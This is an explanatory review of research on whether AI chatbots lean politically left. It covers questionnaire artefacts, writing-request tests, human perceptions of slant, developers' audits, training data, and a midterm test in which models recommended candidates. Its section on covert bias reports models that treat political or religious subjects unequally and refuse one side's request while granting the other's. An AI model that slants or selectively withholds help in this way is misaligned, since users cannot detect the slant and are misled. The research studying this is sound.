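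The opposite habit is agreeing with statements regardless of their content, which researchers who survey people call acquiescence. It produces a lean when more of the statements favour one side. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested this on voting advice applications from seven European countries. A simulated respondent that agreed with every statement matched left and centre parties better than right-wing ones. This may be because many of the statements are proposals for the state to tax, fund or regulate something, such as higher taxes on top earners or on air traffic. A model with no political leaning but a tendency to agree would therefore look left-wing on these questionnaires. The Wahl-O-Mat results call for the same caution, since the German questionnaire was one of the seven.

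Jochen Hartmann's tests of ChatGPT in January 2023 showed an early sign of this problem. Röttger and colleagues report that when Hartmann's team negated the Compass propositions, GPT-3.5 came out much closer to the centre but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

Two checks suggest that acquiescence can't explain the whole lean. In one, Faulborn and colleagues used a formula that gives a score of zero to a model that agrees with everything, and most of the chatbots they tested still scored left of centre.

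For the other check, Ceron and colleagues looked separately at the statements that models rejected. Right-wing parties reject more statements than left-wing ones, so a tendency to reject statements should make a model look right-wing. The models' rejections still matched those of left-wing parties best. The gap was widest for Llama 2 70B, which had 10% alignment with left-wing parties, 5% with centre parties and 2.5% with right-wing parties.

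### Loaded statements

A loaded statement steers the respondent towards an answer. To test how much the choice of statements matters, Faulborn and colleagues compared the Compass with items from the World Values Survey. They prepared three versions of each of their 89 statements (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite) and introduced each version in ten ways. Eleven models answered every combination three times, which gave 88,110 responses. Nine of the ten introductions let the model answer in its own words. The team trained a classifier to label the answers and discarded about a third of the data because the classifier was not confident enough.

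No model came out clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and closer still when asked for its "opinion". GPT-3.5 was well to the left, but further left on the Compass than on the World Values Survey. The Compass also exaggerated the cultural lean of both Mistral models. Even the furthest-left models were only around the middle of the chart's left-wing quarter. Faulborn and colleagues titled their paper *Only a Little to the Left*, though they also call the chatbots' lean "considerable".

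One proposed example of loaded wording concerns welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, which is the right-wing answer. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for, which is the left-wing answer. The first statement brings to mind someone who turns down a job, while the second doesn't say why people need help. A tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same two answers. So would a view common among voters, since the statements don't contradict each other. In this case the Political Compass wording pushed the model to the right, so loaded statements don't always inflate a left lean.

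The two instruments ranked the models in a similar order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 on economics and 0.60 on culture. The Compass can therefore give a rough idea of which models are further left, but it is a poor guide to how far left they are.

### The language of the question

Most published scores come from questions in English. A model trained on text in many languages might answer the same question differently in each. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) call a model a "polyglot" if it gives the same answer in every language and a "multitude" if it behaves like a separate model for each one.

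To tell them apart, Labat and colleagues used questions from the European Values Study that human translators had already put into eight languages. Earlier studies mostly used machine translation, which can change the stance of a statement, as Lerner and Yvon point out. Each question had five answer options, and the team tried all 120 possible orders in each language, with two kinds of label for the options and three ways of ending the prompt, for a total of 5,760 versions of each question.

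They began with more than 30 open models. Only seven gave their most common answer in over 40% of the versions, compared with the 20% expected by chance. None of the seven was a base model, because base models' answers varied too much for a survey to work. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time, or 77% after the team merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree.

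Changing the language affected these seven models' answers more than any of the other changes. Labat and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the answer is independent of a factor and 1 when the two correspond perfectly. Language scored between 0.08 and 0.15, the order of options about 0.05, and the type of label about 0.01. None of these averages is large, but questions differed widely, with some getting nearly the same answer in every language and others getting clearly different ones. The study doesn't place the answers on a left–right scale, so it can't show whether changing the language changes the lean.

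Studies that measure the lean disagree about how much the language of the questions matters. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that gave 15 models a machine-translated Compass in 33 languages. Changing the language moved the scores more than telling the model to play a citizen of another country did. The same paper also describes research that found very few significant differences between languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* finds that language is one of the largest outside influences on the scores, especially on the economic axis. The score on that axis is based on only 18 questions, so a few changed answers can move it a long way.

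*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) also used a small number of questions, scoring answers to 62 statements in each language. The average was −1.1 for English and −2.5 for Portuguese, but about +1.2 for Amharic and Northern Sotho. For German, French, Spanish, Russian and several others, the margin of error included zero. Some of the apparent differences between languages may therefore be noise.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method, measuring how models treat named politicians, countries and companies. It found that language changed the size of the bias but not its direction. That fits Exler and colleagues' Wahl-O-Mat results, where translating from German to English moved a model's score by only a few points. The exceptions in *Bias Beyond Borders* include languages with little text online, in which models may understand the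 questions less well.

### Keeping only the answers that hold up

Ceron and colleagues proposed a remedy for several of these problems. They collected 239 statements from the seven countries' voting advice applications and used English translations. Their procedure for each statement has four steps.

1. Write it in six ways: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. For "Taxes should be increased for top earners", the negation would say that taxes should not be increased and the opposite that they should be reduced.
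2. Put each wording under 12 instructions. These are six ways of asking, such as whether the model agrees or disagrees, or finds the idea beneficial or harmful, each with the two answer labels in both orders.
3. Ask every combination 30 times, because a model's answers vary by chance. This gives 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement.
4. Turn round the answers to the negation and the opposite, so that rejecting a tax cut counts as support for the tax rise.

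A simple way to summarise the result is

S = (A − D) / (A + D)

where A is the number of answers that support the original statement and D the number that oppose it. If a model gives 1,620 supporting answers and 540 opposing ones, S is 1,080 / 2,160, or 0.5. A score of +1 would mean constant support, and 0 an even split.

A model that always answers "agree" would score a perfect 1 without the reversed wordings. With them, its 1,440 answers to the original and the paraphrases count as support, and its 720 answers to the negation and the opposite count as opposition, so S falls to 0.33. The score would be zero if the two groups had equal weight, but only two of the six wordings are reversed.

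Averaging therefore removes only part of the tendency to agree, and Ceron and colleagues don't rely on it. They keep a statement only if the model's answer stays the same across the paraphrases and both label orders, and reverses for the negation and the opposite. The answer must also differ clearly from chance, which means that the 95% confidence interval for the share of agreement includes neither 45% nor 55%. With 30 usable answers, about 22 must fall on the same side.

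The tests are hard even for people. Six students answered 50 of the statements, along with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each. The table shows how closely their answers to each version matched their answers to the original, measured by Cohen's kappa. A fully consistent respondent would score close to 1 for the paraphrase and close to −1 for the other two.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
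| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but all the models were much worse at reversing their answers when a statement's meaning was reversed. Mistral 7B did no better than chance at this. Ceron and colleagues conclude that only the largest models they tested, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, can reliably be said to lean left. Too few of the small models' answers passed the consistency tests to tell whether those models do.

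### What survives, and on which issues

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) accepts that many of the studies have poor methods, but argues that so many matching results must reflect something real. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a dozen studies that give the same quiz to the same model can share the same error. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a better case for the Political Compass test, which is that it gives a consistent basis for comparing many models. It also cites Rozado's finding that different tests, though similar in format, point in the same direction.

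The studies that tried to remove measurement errors are more convincing. GPT-3.5 was left of centre under every wording that Röttger and colleagues tried, on both of Faulborn and colleagues' instruments, and on the statements that passed Ceron and colleagues' tests. The models in these studies are now obsolete, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* found in 2026 that larger models usually score as left-libertarian. The direction of the lean is therefore unlikely to come from the questionnaires.

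The size of the measured lean depends on the wording. In Röttger and colleagues' test, replacing one wording with another while still forcing a choice removed 40% of Mistral's economic lean and about half of GPT-3.5's. How much of the lean is artificial varies by model and test, so no one can give a single figure. A score from one wording of a quiz could easily be twice the score from another.

The remaining lean also varies by policy area. Ceron and colleagues sorted the statements into eight areas and scored the models on each. Answers from the four medium-sized and large models supported a larger welfare state and liberal positions on personal and social matters. They also supported environmental protection, some strongly and some moderately. These are mostly left-wing positions in Europe. But answers from three of the four models also supported law and order, and the models' answers moderately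 favoured free-market economics and restraint in public spending, which are usually right-wing positions. Their answers showed no clear stance on migration, even though it sharply divides left and right.

A questionnaire's choice of issues can create or hide a lean even if none of its statements are loaded. Suppose a model gives left-wing answers to every question about the environment and right-wing answers to every question about crime. On a test with eight environmental questions and two on crime, 80% of its answers would be left-wing, while on a test with five of each it would score exactly in the centre.

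## Does the lean appear when people use chatbots in the ordinary way?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to draft an essay, explain the news or compare candidates than to rate 62 propositions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but that it could investigate the candidates on criteria he chose. Any lean in an exchange like this would show in which facts the chatbot mentions, how it words them and how readily it helps. Questionnaires don't measure these directly, so researchers have built other tests.

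### Requests to write about an issue

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, a test based on writing requests that people had made to chatbots. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations and narrowed them down to about 32,000 that concerned politics. From these they took 212 issues, such as the regulation of cryptocurrency and the ethics of abortion, and 3,916 templates for writing requests, keeping users' misspellings such as "poeem". Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad") and fits into every template, which makes about 2.5 million possible requests. They used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each request.

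They scored the stance of each answer from 1 to 5. An answer scores 1 if it gives only the good side of its subject, 5 if it gives only the bad side, and 3 if it is neutral or ambivalent. A 2 or a 4 mostly takes one side but briefly mentions the other. Refusals form a separate class. The team used Llama 3.1 70B to do the scoring, after comparing it with 12 other models on 500 answers that two researchers had scored by hand. Llama was also one of the models under test, but it almost never scored a text in favour as one against. Most of its errors were between texts that gave only one side and texts that mostly gave that side.

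The team tested eight models in November 2024. It counted a model as having a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of the model's answers to the neutral version received the same score. Every model had a clear default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and took a side on the other 111.

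Taking a side is sometimes appropriate. Twenty-five of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and few people would want a balanced essay on domestic violence. But GPT-4o mini also wrote in favour of cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, both of which divide Americans. It nearly always stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, which divides them at least as much. So the model took sides on some disputed issues but not others, and the disputed causes it supported were mostly environmental and social-justice ones.

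The eight models were very similar. Röttger and colleagues compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models take each stance equally often and 1 when they never take the same stance. Averaged over all issues, the largest difference between any two models was 0.02. The models differed most on China. Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly wrote favourably about China's political system and often wrote neutrally about its internet restrictions, while the other models tended to be negative about both. Newer models differed widely in *The Washington Post*'s test of June 2026, so the similarity may not have lasted, though the much shorter answers in that test may have exaggerated the differences.

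To see which party the models were closer to, the team used opinions from iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. Twenty of its questions matched issues in the test. For each one, they calculated

share in favour − share against

for Democratic voters, Republican voters and each model's answers. The result runs from −1 to +1. On same-sex marriage, for example, Republicans were at −0.24 and the models between +0.91 and +0.95, close to Democrats, who almost all supported it. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance from Democratic voters was about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 from Republicans.

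On ten issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, but the models scored about −0.5. Part of this gap comes from comparing shares of voters with shares of one model's repeated answers, because a model tends to give similar answers each time. That can explain why the models look extreme, but not why their scores so often fall on the Democratic side. The choice of issues could explain some of that, because the team picked issues that matched the website and warns that they may not represent American politics as a whole. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) later extended the test to ten models from six families, and all ten were again closer to Democratic voters.

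The models usually complied when asked to argue for one side. When asked for positive texts, GPT-4o mini wrote consistently positive ones on 167 of the 212 issues, and when asked for negative texts, it wrote consistently negative ones on 197. Some of the 45 issues missing from the first figure are presumably crimes and ideologies that developers don't want their models to praise. However, the model often mentioned the other side unprompted. The more one-sidedly positive its responses to neutral requests on an issue were, the fewer purely negative texts it wrote when asked for them, with a correlation of −0.65 across the issues. A model's default stance can therefore affect its writing even when the user has chosen a side. For example, someone who asks for an attack on gender-inclusive language may get a more hedged text than someone who asks for a defence of it.

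### How the answers look to Democrats and Republicans

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 10,007 Americans to judge the partisan slant of answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers head to head, without being told which model had written which, and made 180,126 judgements in total (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025).

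On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. The Democrats' judgements are stronger evidence of a lean, because Democrats have no obvious motive for finding one in answers they are more likely to agree with, whereas a Republican who expects technology companies to be left-wing might see a slant in any answer.

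OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI, Elon Musk's company, advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, but its models had the second-strongest slant. On average, participants' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A year later, the *Post*'s test also placed OpenAI's model furthest left and Google's among the most balanced. Agreement between two such different methods strengthens the findings about these two companies. The results differed for DeepSeek and xAI. In the *Post*'s test, DeepSeek's newer model leaned far to the left, while xAI's gave nearly as many right-only answers as left-only ones. Differences in either the models or the methods could explain this.

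One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition, because it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or discuss whether executions deter murder, and participants saw it as left-leaning. The researchers also tested models with an added instruction to be neutral. A Google model given this instruction presented strong arguments for both sides and pointed out that the states remain divided.

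The instruction significantly reduced the perceived left lean, particularly among Republicans. Participants also rated the neutral answers as better and trusted them more. These answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". If one added instruction can do this, much of the perceived slant comes from how the answers are presented, which a developer could change without retraining the model. A model's score therefore also depends heavily on whether researchers tested it with such an instruction.

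Perceived slant is a good measure of whether people in both parties will trust a chatbot, but it can't show whether an answer is correct. Hall told Harrison that users may find a false answer neutral and a true one biased. A model trained only to appear neutral might learn to hedge about established facts. This problem would arise with a question about vaccine safety, but the death penalty question largely avoids it, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the death penalty. Harrison adds that neutral answers could favour the status quo, since an answer that recommends nothing gives people no reason to change anything.

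Stray and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in 2026. They took 200 requests from Reddit posts, ten for each of 20 issues. The requests for each issue ranged from strong support for a policy through neutral questions to strong opposition. Five models answered them in their default manner. More than 7,400 Americans gave their own position on an issue, then said whether they approved of an answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick all won more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side, while Grok 4.1 did not. Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, and on a few issues most of the models won more approval from the conservative side.

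Stray and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write balanced answers with one short paragraph for each side, and the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. If conservatives simply distrusted AI more, they would have rated the balanced answers lower as well, so the larger gaps in approval of the default answers must come mostly from the content of those answers. The balanced answers were only a little less popular than answers written entirely from the participant's own side, with approval less than 10% lower.

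The study also found that people approved less of chatbots' answers when requests were politically charged than when they were neutral requests on the same issue. Tests that use only neutrally worded questions may therefore overstate how well chatbots handle politics.

### Developers' tests and covert slant

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November. OpenAI's test checks single answers for five faults, while Anthropic's compares answers to paired requests from opposite political sides. Each company chose its own questions, decided what would count as bias and scored the results itself. When NPR asked OpenAI about political bias in 2026, a spokesperson pointed to a page saying the company monitors its models to keep ChatGPT "politically neutral".

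Stray and colleagues criticise these company tests for giving few details of their methods, using no human raters and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance". Using models instead of human raters is a weakness if the aim is to predict public reactions. Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet accurately predict how users would perceive an answer. The criticism about missing details applies less to Anthropic, which has released its paired requests so that others can run them.

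In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, tested for what they call covert political bias, in which a model treats two sides differently without openly endorsing either. For example, GPT-5.5 agreed to criticise Christianity and listed ten kinds of harm. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered to criticise particular laws, movements and practices instead. Either reply might seem reasonable on its own, and the difference only appears when someone compares them, which an ordinary user has no reason to do.

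The test uses 50 pairs of subjects with opposite political associations, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue for and against each subject. A second model then scores the answers in two ways:

- Sentiment consistency compares the two answers in a pair. The grader looks for 38 techniques, such as quoting only favourable studies or adding caveats for one side, and decides whether the difference between the answers shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
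- Helpfulness consistency rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

The team needs both measures because a model could do well on one and still fail the other. A model that hedged every answer would treat the sides alike but be unhelpful. One that wrote whatever propaganda the user wanted would be helpful, but the team would still count the result as manipulation.

The two measures show less than their names suggest. Helpfulness consistency is an average over all answers, so it doesn't compare the sides. A model that scored 100% on left-wing requests and 50% on right-wing ones would average 75%, the same as a model that scored 75% on both. Sentiment consistency does compare the sides, but it measures only the size of the difference, so a low score is evidence of unequal treatment but not of a left lean. The pairs also don't match exactly. Obama and Reagan had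 different records, so an accurate writer would not criticise them in the same way.

Phan and colleagues then tried to train the difference away. They took Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and trained it by reward on about 500 prompts for each measure. For prompts about framing, the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged balance by comparing each answer with two texts it had written beforehand, one slanted left and one slanted right. The balance score was highest when the answer fell halfway between them. The formula multiplied this score by a usefulness score, so a useless answer scored zero even if it was balanced, and the model being scored could not succeed by refusing everything.

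| Qwen3-14B | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's requests | 82% | 98% |

After training, this small model outscored every leading commercial model in the study on all three measures. The first two results are partly expected, since the team trained the model on the same list of techniques that the grader used, though they used a different grader, GPT-5.5, for the final scores. The third result is better evidence that the training taught something general, because Anthropic's requests follow quite different templates.

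"Balanced" here means midway between a left-wing text and a right-wing text, both written by Gemini. If the right-wing text is milder than the left-wing one, the trained model's standard of neutrality will be skewed to the left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that they tested only single exchanges on American and Western topics.

The team also tried a simpler remedy, which had less effect. They gave Claude models the instructions about even-handedness that Anthropic publishes as part of its system prompt. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell at about the same rate, so the average barely changed. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's result was more encouraging, as people liked the answers more when the models were told to be neutral. The types of request may explain the difference. Someone who asks a general question about the death penalty will probably welcome both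 sides, while someone who asks for an argument against it has reason to find the same answer unhelpful.

### Asking whom to vote for

The most partisan results so far come from a test that Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran before the November 2026 US midterms. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the researchers asked two models who to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

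Both models were given the same races, so the candidates' individual merits can't explain both results. But as in other forced-choice tests, the percentages don't show how strong either preference is. Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, so its recommendations didn't depend only on party.

Both models searched the web before answering. GPT-6.1 Sol more often looked up healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT-6.1 Sol relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT-6.1 Sol also searched more often for Democratic candidates and sometimes overlooked their Republican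 opponents, whereas Grok was more likely to look up candidates from both parties.

Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 24 and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is already in its parameters, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

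The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, although 30 races is a small sample. The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because its refusals are weak evidence of what it would have chosen, and because it writes its own search terms, so its training could still be influencing the result. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If these were instructions, they might also have affected the searches or the choice.

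Convovo got these recommendations through an API, which lets software developers send requests to a model without going through the consumer app. When the researchers asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same question, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI objected that the study therefore doesn't reflect how people experience ChatGPT. Parikh replied that the same preferences could still appear in more general conversations, such as one about which candidate has the strongest position on an issue.

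Anthropic raised a similar objection to a study of factual errors about voting, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The company said that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active in the API. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's API with its website and found similar results. API results may therefore sometimes carry over to the consumer product, but in Convovo's case one gave a recommendation and the other refused.

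A team at Princeton avoided the problem by testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the midterms, a browser extension sent questions about candidates, government policy, local election news and voting choices through each participant's account. It sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

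ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. On average, turning memory on moved answers towards the participant's party by 0.10 standard deviations, slightly less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the participant's party by at least a point in 19% of comparisons and away from it by at least a point in 14%. Most of the movement was therefore ordinary variation, with a small tendency to agree with the participant.

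With memory on, answers to Democratic users shifted by 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democrats, and answers to Republican users shifted by 0.08 towards the Republicans, though the Republican shift was not statistically significant on its own. Answers to Democratic users also listed the Republican candidate first less often, 48% of the time with memory on compared with 56% without it, and this measure did not depend on the grading models. The tone towards candidates and the political slant of the cited websites stayed the same, so the team thinks the difference comes from what the answers emphasise.

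These comparisons show how memory changes ChatGPT's answers, not whether its average answer leans left. They also show that two users with different politics can get slightly different answers to the same question. A researcher who uses an API or a new account measures only the version without memory.

### Why a model can look partisan in one test and balanced in another

The table below compares four models on three quite different tests. The first column gives the share of left-only answers minus the share of right-only ones among the *Post*'s 30-word answers. The other two columns come from Phan and colleagues, who used Anthropic's paired requests for one and their own pairs for the other.

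| Model | Left-only minus right-only | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 77 points | 90% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 points | 82% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 points | 91% | 41% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 points | 53% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are 70 points apart in the first column and nearly equal in the other two. The *Post* asked open questions, so a model could present both sides or argue for either one. Gemini usually presented both, and GPT-5.5 usually argued for the left. A paired request tells the model which side to argue. GPT-5.5 can therefore favor left-wing positions when nobody specifies a side and still help a conservative about as readily as a progressive. GPT-4o mini behaved similarly on *IssueBench*, where it had a default stance on most issues but usually wrote for the other side on request.

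The scores for even-handedness and sentiment consistency also differ because the two measures use different standards. A model scores well on even-handedness if it gives both users comparable help. Sentiment consistency also penalises differences in wording and in the burden of proof, and none of the four models reached 50% on it.

Grok 4.3 shows the opposite pattern. It looked balanced in the *Post*'s test because its right-wing answers nearly cancelled out its left-wing ones. In a paired test, opposite leanings can't cancel out, because every unequal pair lowers the score whichever side it favours.

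Results depend on the model's version as well as the test, so the company's name alone is a poor guide to how its current model will behave. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores for both sentiment and helpfulness consistency of any commercial model that Phan and colleagues tested, while Grok 4.3 had the lowest sentiment score. In Convovo's test, Grok 4.7 favoured Republicans in nine answers out of ten.

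## Does the lean come from the text that models learn from?

Pretraining is the most obvious possible cause. It makes up most of a model's training and trains the model to imitate text, much of which developers take from the same public web. If the web leans left, that would explain why chatbots from rival companies, in China as well as the United States, mostly lean the same way. For this explanation to hold, the text must lean left, models must absorb the lean, and the lean must survive post-training. There is some evidence for all three, but it doesn't yet show how much of the lean in today's chatbots comes from the text.

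### Training a model on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether models absorb political leanings from text. They continued the pretraining of two small, now obsolete models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and from Reddit, six collections in all. They first removed posts that seemed hateful, so that any shift would come from ordinary partisan writing.

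Neither model could answer a questionnaire as a chatbot does. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the team followed each Political Compass proposition with "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with those of words such as "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each proposition, and a separate program classified whether the reply expressed agreement.

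Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. The clearest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit had more effect on RoBERTa's social scores and news had more effect on its economic ones, perhaps because they discuss different subjects. Training on more text, or on the same text more times, did not push the model to the extremes.

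The direction of the shifts makes this experiment informative. A changed score alone would prove little, since Kamal and colleagues found that even film reviews changed more than a third of a model's answers. The politics of the text also affected a task without a questionnaire. When Feng and colleagues turned the retrained models into hate-speech detectors, those trained on left-wing text were a point or two better at judging hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-wing text were slightly better on hate speech against white people.

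More recent evidence concerns attitudes to governments rather than left and right. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments influence chatbots by controlling the media that developers collect as training text. One of their experiments resembled the one on RoBERTa. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. In two further studies, Waight and colleagues found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result they describe as correlational.

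Comparing developers from different countries is a weaker test of whether the lean comes from the training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the languages its model supports and its moderation rules as well as its training text.

Further pretraining gives political text more influence than usual, because the model is trained on a concentrated set of it at the end. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among recipes, product pages and computer manuals. The experiments therefore show that political text can shift a model's political leaning, but not that the ordinary mixture does.

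### Counting left-wing and right-wing documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training text of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, to find out what the ordinary mixture contains. They chose these three because their pretraining collections don't overlap. They drew a random sample of about 200,000 to 500,000 documents from most collections, leaving out sections of code and mathematics and anything not in English. The figures below come from their September 2026 update.

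| Collection | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
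| Preference data | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every collection had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many. Together, the two kinds made up about 5.4% of the pretraining and midtraining documents on average and 2.5% of the post-training ones. The rest counted as neutral, which includes centrist writing but is mostly text with no political subject, such as casual conversation, programming questions and medical research.

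Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, sorted the documents. They were instructed to look for partisan terms ("death tax" on the right, "estate tax" on the left), support for either party's positions, and one-sided coverage. A document therefore counted as left if it fitted the views of American progressives.

The models used to sort the documents may themselves lean left, which could distort the count. A model that treats progressive writing as normal might label it neutral and so undercount left-leaning documents. The errors fit that pattern. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. This kind of error would make the lead of left-leaning documents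 look smaller than it is.

The opposite error, labelling a neutral document as political, is harder to assess. The classifier made this error on 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be much lower in the training collections, where few documents discuss politics, but neutral documents outnumber political ones there by about 17 to one. If the classifier mislabelled just one neutral document in 100, these mistakes would make up nearly a fifth of the text labelled political in pretraining, and more than a third in the fine-tuning examples. Nobody knows whether such mistakes would favour the left or the right. The direction of the imbalance in pretraining is fairly secure, but a precise ratio such as 6.29 is less certain.

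Ceron and colleagues describe the political documents by topic and by news outlet. Both sides wrote about the federal government, climate change and relations with China. The left-leaning documents focused more on racial and sexual minorities, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones on taxes, markets, Christianity, guns and abortion law.

The team compared news outlets to check the classifier. It used 94 of the most-visited American news sites, whose articles people had rated for slant. It called an outlet left-leaning if more of its rated articles leaned left than right, however many were neutral. It then matched the outlets to web addresses in three of the pretraining collections. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 86% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3.

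These percentages are less striking than they look, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left's share would have been 79%. So the check mainly confirms that more of the popular American news sites fall on the left than on the right by this definition. That imbalance could still be a source of left-leaning text. The team calls the check "classifier-free", but it counts only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right. The 94 outlets also supplied only about a fifth of Dolma 3's political documents, so the check leaves out most of the political text.

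Whether a model learns from books or from the web may matter as much as the politics of the text. Feng and colleagues noticed in 2023 that the BERT family of models, which had learned partly from books, gave more socially conservative answers than the GPT family, which had learned more from the web. They suggested that modern web pages are more liberal than older books. They acknowledged that human feedback could explain part of the difference, because OpenAI had used it on the newer GPT models.

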